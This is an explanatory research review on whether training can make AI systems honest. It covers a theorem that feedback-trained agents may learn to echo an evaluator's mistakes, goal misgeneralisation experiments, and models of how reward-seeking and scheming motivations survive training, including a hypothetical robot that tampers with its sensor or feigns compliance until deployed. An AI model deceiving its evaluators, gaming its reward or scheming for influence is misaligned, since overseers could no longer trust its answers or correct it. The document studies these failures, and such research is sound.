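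This avoids needing a reporter that translates every human concept, but requires a precise account of what counts as an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes research on mathematical explanations of neural networks, which combines the study of their internal mechanisms with formal verification. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* states that the organisation no longer pursues most of the approaches in the original report. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a further statement of its plans, anomaly detection has become optional.

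## An impossibility theorem for training on feedback alone

Christiano and colleagues rejected training methods one at a time by finding a counterexample to each. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues published a theorem about the class of methods that depend only on an agent's behaviour and an evaluator's feedback. Such methods cannot guarantee honest answers, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. The theorem's main condition is that nothing in the training favours an honest agent over others that perform equally well.

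### Agents in causal influence diagrams

Friedl and colleagues describe an agent and its surroundings with a *causal influence diagram*, a Bayesian network whose arrows stand for causes. It has three types of variables. *Chance* variables follow fixed probabilities, the agent chooses the *decision* variables, and *utility* variables measure how well the agent does. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that chooses which posts to show a user. The choice of posts is the decision, the user's opinion is a chance variable, and clicks are the utility. The posts influence the opinion, and both influence the clicks. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe before it chooses.

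A policy supplies the probabilities for the decision, which the diagram leaves out. What Friedl and colleagues call a *distribution* σ replaces the probabilities of some chance variables, for instance by making difficult questions more common. An *agent* is a function Γ that returns a policy Γ(σ) for every distribution σ. It is *robustly capable* on a set S of distributions if Γ(σ) is optimal with respect to a utility function U for every σ in S.

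A *training strategy* consists of a utility function that depends only on what the developers can observe, a procedure for collecting data, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a new agent. Each row of the data records a distribution, the agent's policy, the observable variables and the utility. Two networks that follow the same policy under every distribution count as the same agent, even if they compute their answers differently.

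### Truthful answers and honest answers

An answer is *truthful* if it matches the world and *honest* if it matches the agent's beliefs. Let M* be the diagram of the real environment and Mᴬ the agent's own model of it. If the agent observes o and answers a question about Y with the value y, the answer is truthful when Y = y. It is honest when

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ,

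with all probabilities taken from Mᴬ.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside. If the linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time and the referee repeats one of their mistakes, his call is honest but not truthful. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he believes somebody has bribed them, so he ignores a correct report and disallows a valid goal. His call is honest too. He had all the information he needed, but his model of the linesmen was wrong.

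The definition treats a question as a request for the agent's best guess. Friedl and colleagues note that it would have to change if the agent were asked for a probability or an average. If an agent gives probability 0.4 to a diamond being in the vault, 0.35 to its being in a robber's pack and 0.25 to its having been sold, the honest answer is "in the vault", even though the agent thinks that answer is more likely false than true.

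Checking whether a model is honest requires some access to its beliefs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) avoids this problem by treating a model's consistent answers as its beliefs. It counts a statement as a lie if the statement contradicts one of these beliefs and the model intends the listener to accept it. A model that always gave the answer its evaluator would accept could pass this test, because its answers would be consistent.

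An observer cannot infer a system's beliefs from its behaviour in a single environment either. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour alone is not enough to infer whether a system regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

### Why truth seems a good substitute for honesty

Developers who cannot see an agent's beliefs cannot reward honesty directly, but they can reward true answers when they know the truth. If an agent receives 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, its expected reward equals the probability it assigns to its answer. For example, a referee who is 99 per cent sure a player was offside expects a reward of 0.99 for saying so and 0.01 for denying it. The agent therefore does best by reporting its best guess, even if that guess is sometimes wrong.

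For very capable agents, Friedl and colleagues prove a closer connection. They build on *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which showed that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's best decision changes.

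Suppose an agent judges whether a program is correct without seeing it, and earns 1 for a true answer. It believes that 80 per cent of programs are correct. Somebody inserts a fault into a fraction q of the programs and tells the agent the value of q. The probability that a program is correct becomes 0.8(1 − q), so the agent switches its answer from "correct" to "incorrect" when q passes 0.375. An observer who sees the switch can recover the original probability as 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. If the agent may fall short of the best expected score by up to 0.02, it may switch slightly early or late, so the observer can only narrow the original probability to between about 0.78 and 0.82.

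The online post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* extends the intuition to longer chains of causes. An agent that keeps control of its utility through many disturbances must know how the utility's direct causes affect it, what affects those causes, and so on up the chain.

Friedl and colleagues combine this theorem with the condition that the agent's observations determine the true answer, so that M* gives that answer probability 1. As the agent's regret δ shrinks, its model approaches M* and gives the true answer a probability of at least 1 − Cδ, for some constant C. Once Cδ falls below 1/2, the true answer is the agent's best guess, and honest and truthful policies are the same. The condition requires certainty, so a referee whose linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time does not meet it.

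These results leave open what the agent will do when nobody rewards it. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder gets the object and pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. The auction encourages honest bids because the winner actually receives the object. A deployed language model usually receives no reward for a true answer, so its honesty in deployment depends on the goal that training gave it.

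### The engineer and the programs

In Friedl and colleagues' main example, an agent learns from an engineer's verdicts to judge whether programs are correct. Let Y be the program's true status, E the engineer's verdict and D the agent's answer. The training reward is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. The engineer can determine whether the training programs are correct, but some other programs contain faults too subtle for the engineer to find. The programs in the table below are illustrations.

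| Program | True status (Y) | Engineer's verdict (E) | In training | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds two numbers | correct | correct | yes | correct | correct |
| Subtracts where it should add | incorrect | incorrect | yes | incorrect | incorrect |
| Sorts lists but loses an item if there are exactly 65,536 | incorrect | correct | no | incorrect | correct |
| Divides by an unfamiliar but valid shortcut | correct | incorrect | no | correct | incorrect |

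We assume in the honest agent's column that the agent understands all four programs. An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer the evaluator believes. It generalizes the human simulator, because the evaluator may also be a machine.

### Mistakes that the agent can learn

The engineer might also make mistakes in training. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake *learnable* if the agent's observations o make one answer the best guess about the verdict and a different answer the best guess about the truth. In symbols, some question about a variable Y and some σ in S satisfy

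arg max Pr(E = y | o) ≠ arg max Pr(Y = y | o),

where arg max picks out the value y with the highest probability.

If the engineer misjudges 10 per cent of programs at random, the agent cannot learn to predict the mistakes, and the true answer still matches the verdict 90 per cent of the time. But suppose the engineer approves 80 per cent of the programs that fail on very large numbers, all of which are faulty. The agent then earns 0.8 on average for calling such a program correct and 0.2 for calling it faulty.

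Whether an agent can learn a mistake also depends on what it can observe, and having more information can give it more reason to be dishonest. If the engineer approves only 30 per cent of these faulty programs, truthfully calling them incorrect earns 0.7 on average and remains the better answer. But if all of those approvals happen on Friday afternoons and the agent knows the time, it can earn a full reward by calling the programs correct on Friday afternoons and incorrect otherwise.

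Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes on S, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. The proof has three steps:

1. Let y* be the best guess about the truth and y_E the best guess about the verdict. By the definition of a learnable mistake, they differ in at least one case.
2. The reward depends on matching the verdict, so every optimal policy answers y_E in that case. A robustly capable agent follows an optimal policy.
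3. By the earlier result on capable agents, the agent believes y*. Its answer is therefore dishonest.

The theorem concerns optimal agents, but an honest agent may score only slightly below the optimum. If the programs that fail on large numbers make up 1 per cent of the questions, an honest agent loses 0.6 on each, or 0.006 per question on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best score could still produce an honest agent.

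The proof also establishes less about new situations than the word "simulator" suggests. An agent could call the programs with this one fault correct, give its honest opinion of everything else, including programs unlike any in training, and still be robustly capable on S. But the mistakes in the training feedback do rule out an agent that is honest everywhere, which correct feedback would have allowed.

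Step 3 assumes more than good performance in training. The result on beliefs applies to agents that perform well under every mixture of *local* changes, which alter one variable without reference to the others. It also requires that the observations be enough to determine the answer. An agent that is optimal only on S might share the engineer's false belief, and then the same wrong answer would be honest.

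### Mistakes only outside training

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who is always right in training. It rests on a lemma about goals in general and on the earlier definition of *ambiguous* goals. Here, two utility functions U and Ũ are ambiguous if they have the same optimal policies under every σ in S. Ũ *diverges substantially* from U if, under some distribution, every policy optimal for Ũ scores far below the best possible under U. Friedl and colleagues do not quantify "far".

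Lemma 1 assumes that a training strategy may output any agent that is robustly capable on S with respect to U. If U and a substantially divergent Ũ are ambiguous on S, the strategy may output an agent that pursues Ũ on new distributions and does badly by the standard of U. To prove this, take an agent Γ whose policies are optimal for Ũ under every possible distribution:

1. For each σ in S, Γ(σ) is optimal for Ũ. Since U has the same optimal policies there, Γ(σ) is also optimal for U.
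2. Γ is therefore robustly capable on S with respect to U, so the strategy may output it.
3. Under some distribution σ̃, every policy that is optimal for Ũ scores far below the best possible under U, and so does Γ(σ̃). This σ̃ must lie outside S, because the optimal policies match inside it.

For the theorem, U gives 1 for an answer that is the best guess about the truth and 0 otherwise, while Ũ gives 1 for an answer that matches the evaluator's verdict and 0 otherwise. An evaluator who makes no mistakes on S makes both functions favour the same answers there. Outside S, there is some distribution on which the evaluator is wrong. If σ̃ produces only the faulty sorting program from the table, "incorrect" earns 1 under U and 0 under Ũ, and "correct" earns 0 and 1. Lemma 1 then gives the result:

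*If the evaluator makes no mistakes on S but does on some distribution outside it, a training strategy that is indifferent between the agents robustly capable on S may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.*

The argument resembles the proof from Bayes' rule but requires only the best policies to match. The premise about the evaluator is mild, because almost any real evaluator would make a mistake on some possible distribution.

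### What "may" and "indifferent" mean

Theorem 5.2 does not establish how likely training is to produce the simulator, or how much harm the simulator would do in practice. The theorem holds whether a training method produces the simulator once in a million runs or every time. The distribution σ̃ can consist entirely of programs that fool the engineer, but if only 2 per cent of deployed programs do so, the simulator still answers correctly 98 per cent of the time.

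Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The conclusion follows quickly from this premise, and the proof mainly establishes that a simulator is always among the agents the strategy may output.

The premise also limits how broadly we can read the result. Friedl and colleagues summarise it as ruling out any strategy that depends only on behaviour and produces an honest agent with certainty. But a training program with a fixed starting network and random seed always produces the same network, and the theorem does not rule out that this network is honest. It implies only that developers who know nothing beyond the agent's performance on S cannot be certain that the network is honest. If they learned that their procedure reliably favours honest agents, the strategy would stop being indifferent even though the training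 had not changed. The theorem therefore does not account for inductive bias.

### Assumptions about the world and its variables

Theorem 5.1 and the result on truth and honesty depend on Richens and Everitt's theorem and its conditions, but Lemma 1 and Theorem 5.2 do not. One condition is that some change in the environment would change the best policy. Their theorem also holds only for "almost all" diagrams, since finely balanced exceptions exist. In one exception, a variable affects how widely the utility varies but not its average, so the agent's decisions cannot reveal what it knows about that variable.

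A more restrictive condition is that the agent makes a single decision, which does not affect any other cause of its utility. Judging a finished program meets this condition because the judgement does not alter the program, but watering a greenhouse violates it because the robot changes the soil that determines its score. The condition also excludes an agent that argues for its answer and changes the engineer's mind. Richens and Everitt expected their theorem to extend to such cases. Ceriscioli and Mohan have since proved a version for agents whose actions affect their environment, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025). Friedl and colleagues describe this result as a partial generalisation.

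The theorem about causal models also covers only the variables that influence the agent's utility. If an engineer judges a program by its appearance alone, its actual correctness may have no effect on the reward. An agent could then earn the maximum reward without representing correctness. Asking such an agent whether the program is correct would fail even if the agent were honest, because it had never learned this.

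Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the real environment and that every question refers clearly to one of them. This sets aside the difficulty of translating between a machine's concepts and human ones. It makes Theorem 5.2 stronger, because training can fail to produce honesty even when no translation is needed. Their assumption that the evaluator has a correct model of the world also strengthens the theorem. But the definition of honesty depends on shared variables, and they ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerned something with no counterpart in the agent's model.

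### Strategies outside the theorem

Developers can add training cases on which the evaluator would be wrong, if they know the truth some other way. For example, they could plant a subtle fault in a program and label the program "incorrect" even though the engineer would approve it. But the engineer and the person who planted the fault then count as a single, better-informed evaluator. The theorem still applies to this combined evaluator, which the agent may learn to simulate, as in the vault example. This approach escapes the theorem only if the combined evaluator is right under every possible distribution.

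Other strategies use information about the agent's internal workings. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, look for patterns in a network's activations that indicate the truth even when its answers are wrong. They built 12 data sets and trained language models to make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Friedl and colleagues also suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, to provide feedback.

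Access to the internal workings is not enough if the training objective ignores them, as in the vault example, where the loss only compared answers with labels. Training a tool to read beliefs from activations leaves a similar ambiguity if the truth and the evaluator's opinion agree in every training example.

A strategy falls outside the theorem only if it treats honest agents and simulators differently. Many entries to the Alignment Research Center's competition added penalties or rewards for this purpose. Ordinary training may also treat them differently, without these additions, if gradient descent finds one kind of agent more easily than the other.

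## Which of the equivalent goals training selects

Training returns a single network, even when many others would have scored equally well. A training procedure's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it favour one of these networks over the others. The bias can come from the architecture, the starting weights, the optimisation method or an earlier stage of training. If the result were random, repeated training runs with the sensor covered would sometimes produce the outcome goal and sometimes the signal goal. If it is systematic, people may be able to predict which goal training will produce.

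### Identical training, different networks

Chance does play a part. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline *underspecified* when it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. They also repeated the last stage of training 30 times for BiT, a larger model already trained on other images. They then tested every resulting model on altered photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in varied settings.

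| Test images | ResNet-50, mean accuracy | Standard deviation between copies | BiT, mean accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 55.5% | 0.8 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points | 46.2% | 1.9 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points | 52.0% | 0.5 points |

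A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly predicted its accuracy on the altered ones. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on about 25 per cent of ordinary photographs of the kinds of objects in ObjectNet, and on 51 per cent of the ObjectNet photographs. Outside artificial tests, ten copies of a model that detects eye disease also varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test images.

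D'Amour and colleagues use "underspecification" for cases where a more reliable rule would have scored just as well, and they attribute it to a lack of positivity. They distinguish it from cases in which the data favour the wrong rule. For example, a classifier of skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks may reflect information that the photograph lacks, so the most accurate classifier on those data has to use them. An evaluator's learnable mistakes also make the data favour the wrong rule.

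These accuracy figures don't show which rules the networks followed, because pixelation removes information and would lower accuracy somewhat under any rule. Finding out which rule a network has learned requires a test on which the candidate rules give different answers.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a test with pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. A network could sort these pictures correctly by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position. A network with three fully connected layers learned to sort them by position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the layout changed.

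Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a *shortcut* because it works on new data from the training distribution but fails on data that differ systematically. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut. So the architecture can determine which rule a network learns from the same pictures.

Some biases recur across many networks. Standard image classifiers rely heavily on texture and largely ignore overall shape, so they label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took the scan, for instance from a metal token in the picture, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. This case resembles the greenhouse sensor because the token belongs to the measuring procedure rather than the patient. But the network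 used the token as evidence for a diagnosis, and a network with either goal could use a measurement that way.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, released in 2021 and published in 2022. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. They trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the hazards but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

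The share of coins collected is a poor measure of this failure, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun*, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while an agent that only moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 per cent. *CoinRun* suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. It also shows the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

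Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels largely prevented the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* replicated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough. The agent then went to coins anywhere, including places where it had never seen one. Variety helped less in a maze where Langosco and colleagues had placed cheese in the top right corner. The agent kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

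The change can also be gradual. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents from their own corner maze on 122 versions of one level, each with the cheese in a different place. Agents trained on more separating levels reached the cheese in more of these places. So a network can behave as if it had the intended goal in part of the maze and a proxy goal elsewhere.

Langosco and colleagues also found two different proxies inside one agent. Their training method uses the same rewards to train an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave high values to positions at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor's behaviour fitted a goal of moving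 right, while the critic's estimates fitted a goal of being at the wall.

In a second maze, the reward was a yellow line. The agent later chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape. In a third maze, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and there were twice as many chests as keys during training. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training favoured keys because the agent encountered them more often than rewards. The misdirected behaviour in their experiments was consistent across random seeds, which is evidence of a systematic bias.

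None of these experiments separates an outcome from a sensor's measurement of it. The coin and the wall are both things in the game, and the programmed reward was correct. The coin result is not evidence for signal goals either. Touching the coin still earned a reward of 10 in the test levels, so an agent that pursued reward and knew where it came from would have fetched the coin. The agent's behaviour fitted neither the intended goal nor a goal about reward.

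### What makes a feature easy to learn

*Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes two properties that affect which feature a network relies on. *Predictivity* is how closely a feature correlates with the label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract and use it. In the covered greenhouse, water and a wet reading are equally predictive, so which one the network relies on must depend on their availability.

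Availability is hard to define independently of what networks end up learning. Researchers often equate it with simplicity, but *Sometimes less is more* lists several incompatible meanings of "simple". A simple feature may vary slowly across the input, need few parameters, depend on few dimensions of the input, or have a short description as a program. Another test is whether a linear function can read the feature from the network before training starts. These tests can give different answers about the greenhouse. For example, a one-pixel warning light depends on few dimensions of the input but doesn't vary slowly across it.

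Networks do not always learn the shortcut first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) trained a network on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The researchers constructed two shortcut labels, and early in training the network learned one faster than the true label and the other more slowly. They also found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label increased, so predictivity and availability are not independent.

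This makes it risky to assume that shortcuts are easier to learn. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026), which analyses language models trained on rewards for final answers, measures difficulty by the number of examples needed to learn a feature. It then assumes that shortcut features need far fewer examples than chains of causal reasoning, because shortcuts often depend on local cues. That may be true of many shortcuts, but assuming it means assuming which rule training selects.

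Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain how the amount of data can affect the choice. They treat learning as compression, where the total to minimize is the length of the rule's description plus the length of the data's description once the rule is known. Their theory predicts that a network will switch from a simple rule to a complex one only when the complex rule shortens the data's description by more than it lengthens the rule's.

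Suppose that the labels follow the outcome, that the outcome rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the signal rule, and that each separating case adds 10 bits to the signal rule's total. If these cases occur once in 10,000 days, a million days will include a hundred of them, which add 1,000 bits and make the two totals equal. From then on, the outcome rule has the smaller total. If separating cases never occur, the signal rule keeps the smaller total however much data the grower collects.

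More data can also make training more likely to select the goal about measurement. If a grader's mistakes follow a complicated pattern, modeling that pattern does not improve a learner's fit enough to justify the added complexity when data is scarce, but it may when there is more data. Marty and colleagues likewise identify conditions under which limiting the data prevents a network from learning complex, unreliable cues.

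### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed the *behavioral selection model*, an account of which motivations would survive training. In this model, a network is a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence what the network does. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others. A pattern is *fit* if the actions it causes in training make it more likely to influence the network's behaviour in deployment.

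The model represents the possible results of a pattern's actions as a causal graph. In simplified form, the main path is

actions → results on the task → reward → return → influence through deployment → long-term consequences.

A pattern may pursue any point on this path. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* restates the model and describes three families of motivations that fit training as well as possible. The greenhouse examples are illustrations.

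| Family | What the patterns pursue | Greenhouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Influence through deployment, or something just before it on the path, such as reward | The robot waters because watering earns reward |
| Schemers | A consequence of having influence | The robot waters so that the grower will deploy it, after which it can divert the water supply |
| Kludges | A mixture of things further back on the path, which together produce the fittest behaviour | The robot values damp soil, turns on the tap every morning and avoids dry readings |

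A pure outcome goal also comes earlier on the path, since watering happens before the reading and the reward. It can be maximally fit while the panel is on. But if the cloth is available in training and earns a reward of 0.9, a robot that values only the water becomes less fit than one that pursues the reward. Redwood Research notes that *inoculation prompting*, which means instructing a model in training to exploit flaws in the reward, can bring well-intentioned motivations closer to maximal fitness. A model that follows instructions then has a reason to take the rewarded action.

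When several motivations are about equally fit, the one training selects depends on what Redwood Research calls *implicit priors*. These are properties other than behaviour that make some motivations more likely to arise or persist. They act like the priors in the argument from Bayes' rule, but they belong to the training process rather than to an observer, so they can change during training.

One such property distinguishes fitness-seekers from schemers. A schemer needs extra reasoning to check whether seeking reward still serves its long-term goal. If the answer is always yes in training, this reasoning never affects behaviour and may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. The argument doesn't apply to an outcome goal, which needs no such check.

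The signal goal includes several equivalent goals. A language model often receives one reward at the end of an *episode*, the set of actions that share a reward. The goal of maximizing reward for the whole episode then produces the same behavior as the goal of maximizing the return for the current action only. If rewards arrive at several points, the two goals can lead to different behavior.

A third pattern might seek reinforcement itself. Some training algorithms limit how far one update can change the probability of an action, usually to about 20 per cent. Beyond that limit, a higher return brings no more reinforcement, so training may favour a pattern that seeks reinforcement over one that sacrifices a lot for extreme returns. Redwood Research concludes that there is no special reason to expect a fitness-seeker to pursue reward rather than some other signal.

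The model predicts motivations only as far as selection shapes them. Redwood Research acknowledges that nobody knows how close the final motivations will come to maximal fitness, and that training may never explore some motivations. In 2026, Mallen clarified that the model leaves out reflection, which might turn out to be the main cause of an AI system's motivations. Mallen also expects these motivations to change in deployment through something like cultural evolution, as systems communicate and accumulate memories.

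### Which goal is simpler

The most common argument that training selects signal goals is that they are simpler. Suppose a language model trains on 1,000 kinds of task, and the intended outcome of each takes 30 bits to describe. Listing all the outcomes takes 30,000 bits, while "get a high grade" takes the same few hundred bits however many tasks there are. Redwood Research similarly argues that training on any task can reinforce a single goal that applies in every context, whereas a goal specific to one task is reinforced only by training on that task.

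The opposite argument is that training favors the goal about outcomes. A language model learns about water, working programs and honest answers from text before reinforcement learning begins, and the instructions for each task usually name the desired outcome. "Do what the instructions ask" is therefore also a single goal for all 1,000 tasks, with no need to list the outcomes. The instructions seldom describe the grader, so a model that pursues the grade has to infer what that particular grader rewards.

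A greenhouse robot trained from scratch lacks these advantages. Nobody tells it to water the plants, and it starts with no concept of water. If the sensor reading is one of its inputs, it receives the signal as a single number but must infer the state of the soil. The simplicity argument therefore favours the signal goal much more clearly here than for a pretrained model with written instructions.

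Accurate instructions don't guarantee an outcome goal either. Redwood Research describes a possible model that thinks of itself as a helpful assistant but has come to believe, through training, that users want whatever earns reward. It aims to follow instructions but behaves mostly like a reward-seeker. A grader could teach this belief by repeatedly rewarding behavior that doesn't match the instructions.

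There is no neutral way to compare how long the two goals' descriptions are, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. For a trained network, the relevant measure is how much its existing weights must change for each goal.

### Speed and the order of learning

Training may also favor a goal that takes less computation to pursue. A model that reasons about the grader before every answer does more computation than one that pursues the task directly. If this reasoning takes 50 extra words and the penalty is 0.0001 per word, the first model loses 0.005 reward per answer. Even this small penalty can determine which goal training selects when the goals otherwise earn the same reward.

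This advantage disappears if the reward-seeking model doesn't need to repeat its reasoning. Redwood Research points out that a network can store most of the results of that reasoning and act as though it wanted a high return, without working out how to get one each time. Speed can also favour a goal about the signal when the outcome is hard to judge. A robot can read the moisture sensor immediately, but may have to inspect several pots to check that all the plants have water. A robot with the outcome goal will often rely on the sensor too, so fast behaviour doesn't reveal which goal it has.

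The order in which a network learns concepts matters because learning the first useful one reduces the error that drives learning of the others. Suppose a reward model computes pM + qrW, so that it uses the reading directly but needs two steps to represent the water. Its target is 1 on watered days. The weight p starts at 0, q and r start at 0.1, and all three follow the gradient in very small steps. At first, a small increase in p changes the output ten times as much as the same increase in q or r, so p grows faster and removes most of the error before qr has grown much. Training ends with p at about 0.935 and qr at about 0.065. A robot that maximises this reward uses the cloth when it can, because the weight on the reading exceeds 0.9.

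Suppose instead that earlier training taught the network about water, so q and r start at 0.9. The same procedure on the same data then ends with p at about 0.07 and qr at about 0.93. This robot waters the plants even after a leak has wet the sensor. In both cases, the first concept to become usable gets most of the weight, and what the network had learned beforehand determines which concept that is.

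Pretraining does not automatically favor goals about outcomes, because the training text also covers graders, test scores and reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect in which the solution a model learns can depend strongly on the strategies it tries first. A model's first successes may therefore determine whether training strengthens reasoning about the task or about the grader.

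### How reward-seeking could spread

A 2026 analysis, *Physics of RL*, turns these ideas into a small mathematical model. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Let p be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, u the average reward of such attempts, and v the average reward of the others. The expected reward is

J = pu + (1 − p)v.

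The analysis calls u the reward-seeking skill and v the *local skill*, because the behaviour behind v may help on one task but transfer poorly to others. If u exceeds v, training makes reward-seeking more common. Each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it, so when reward-seeking is rare at first, nearly all the practice goes to the local skill. If v catches up with u before reward-seeking has become more common, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stays rare.

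Reward-seeking can dominate on a single task if it starts with a large advantage or if the skill improves quickly once the model uses it. Training on more tasks can favor reward-seeking if what the model learns about it on one task carries over to the others. The analysis finds that the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be before it dominates. The boundary at which it begins to dominate is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

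A simplified calculation shows how such a line can arise. Suppose that u stays fixed, that the gap u − v starts at 0.4, and that practice on each task closes it by 4 per cent per step. The gap then sums to about 0.4/0.04 = 10 over all steps. Under gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1, the log odds of reward-seeking rise by about Fp(u − v) per step while p is small, where F is the boost from other tasks. So 1/p falls by about F(u − v) per step, or 10F in total. Reward-seeking takes over if this total is larger than the starting value of 1/p.

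Suppose there are N tasks and each of the others contributes a tenth as much as the task itself. Then F = 1 + 0.1(N − 1). If p starts at 0.01, then 1/p starts at 100 and F must exceed 10, which requires a little over 90 tasks. If p starts at 0.001, F must exceed 100, which requires a little over 990. A tenfold drop in the starting probability therefore requires about ten times as many tasks.

*Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern in simulations where the tasks differ, provided that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. The main version treats reward-seeking and local skills as unrelated, although getting better at a task should also help a reward-seeking model do that task. It also ignores penalties on the length of a model's reasoning. A commenter on the post objected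 that if reward-seeking merely draws on local skill, a model may gain nothing from the extra learning it requires. The post proposes testing the equations on language models in which researchers can measure or set the skills and the transfer between tasks.

The model also predicts a habit of reasoning, which is not quite the same as a signal goal. Its definition of a reward-seeker includes AI systems that pursue reward only as a means to something else. The definition covers any reasoning about the grading process, whether about what the grader wants or about a number in memory.

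The prediction about varied training depends most on the assumption that the alternatives to reward-seeking are local. A habit of following instructions is not local, because practice on one task can improve it on others. If it transfers as well as reward-seeking does, the factor F speeds up the closing of the gap as much as the growth of reward-seeking, so 1/p falls by about 10 in total, whatever the number of tasks. With one task or a thousand, reward-seeking stays rare if p starts at 0.01, but becomes the more common pattern if earlier training has already raised p to 0.2.

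## Whether there is a fact about which goal a system has

Predictions about which goal training selects assume that a trained network has one goal rather than another. The CoinRun agent gives some reason to doubt this, because its actor behaved as if it valued moving right while its critic gave the highest values to the end wall. There are two possible reasons why we might be unable to tell whether a robot pursues water or a wet reading. The robot may have one of these goals, but the data do not show which (*underdetermination*). Or there may be nothing about the robot that makes either answer correct (*indeterminacy*), in which case even complete knowledge of it would not settle the question.

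Three robots that trained with the panel on illustrate the difference.

| | Panel on | Cloth within reach | Leak has already wet the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering robot | waters the plants | waters the plants | waters the plants |
| Cloth robot | waters the plants | wets only the sensor | leaves them dry |
| Mixed robot | waters the plants | wets only the sensor | waters the plants |

The watering robot and the cloth robot are a case of underdetermination. While the panel is on, no record of their behaviour distinguishes them, but they already differ in what they would do without it.

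The mixed robot is harder to describe. By the thresholds worked out earlier, using the cloth requires the weight on the reading to be above 0.9, and watering during a leak requires it to be below 0.8. No weight fits both choices, so neither goal nor any blend of the two explains them.

Some other fact might still explain the robot's actions. It may have failed to notice the leak, or it may value wetting the sensor itself. But if its network contains only two habits, one triggered by the sight of a cloth and the other by a dripping pipe, then its goal is indeterminate. We could predict everything the robot will do, and there would be nothing left to discover about whether it wants the water or the reading.

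### Rabbits, sums and emeralds

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that translation is indeterminate in this sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives his example. A speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and a translator writes down "rabbit". The speaker later accepts the word when a rabbit is present and rejects it when there is only an owl. But wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so the same evidence supports "undetached rabbit part".

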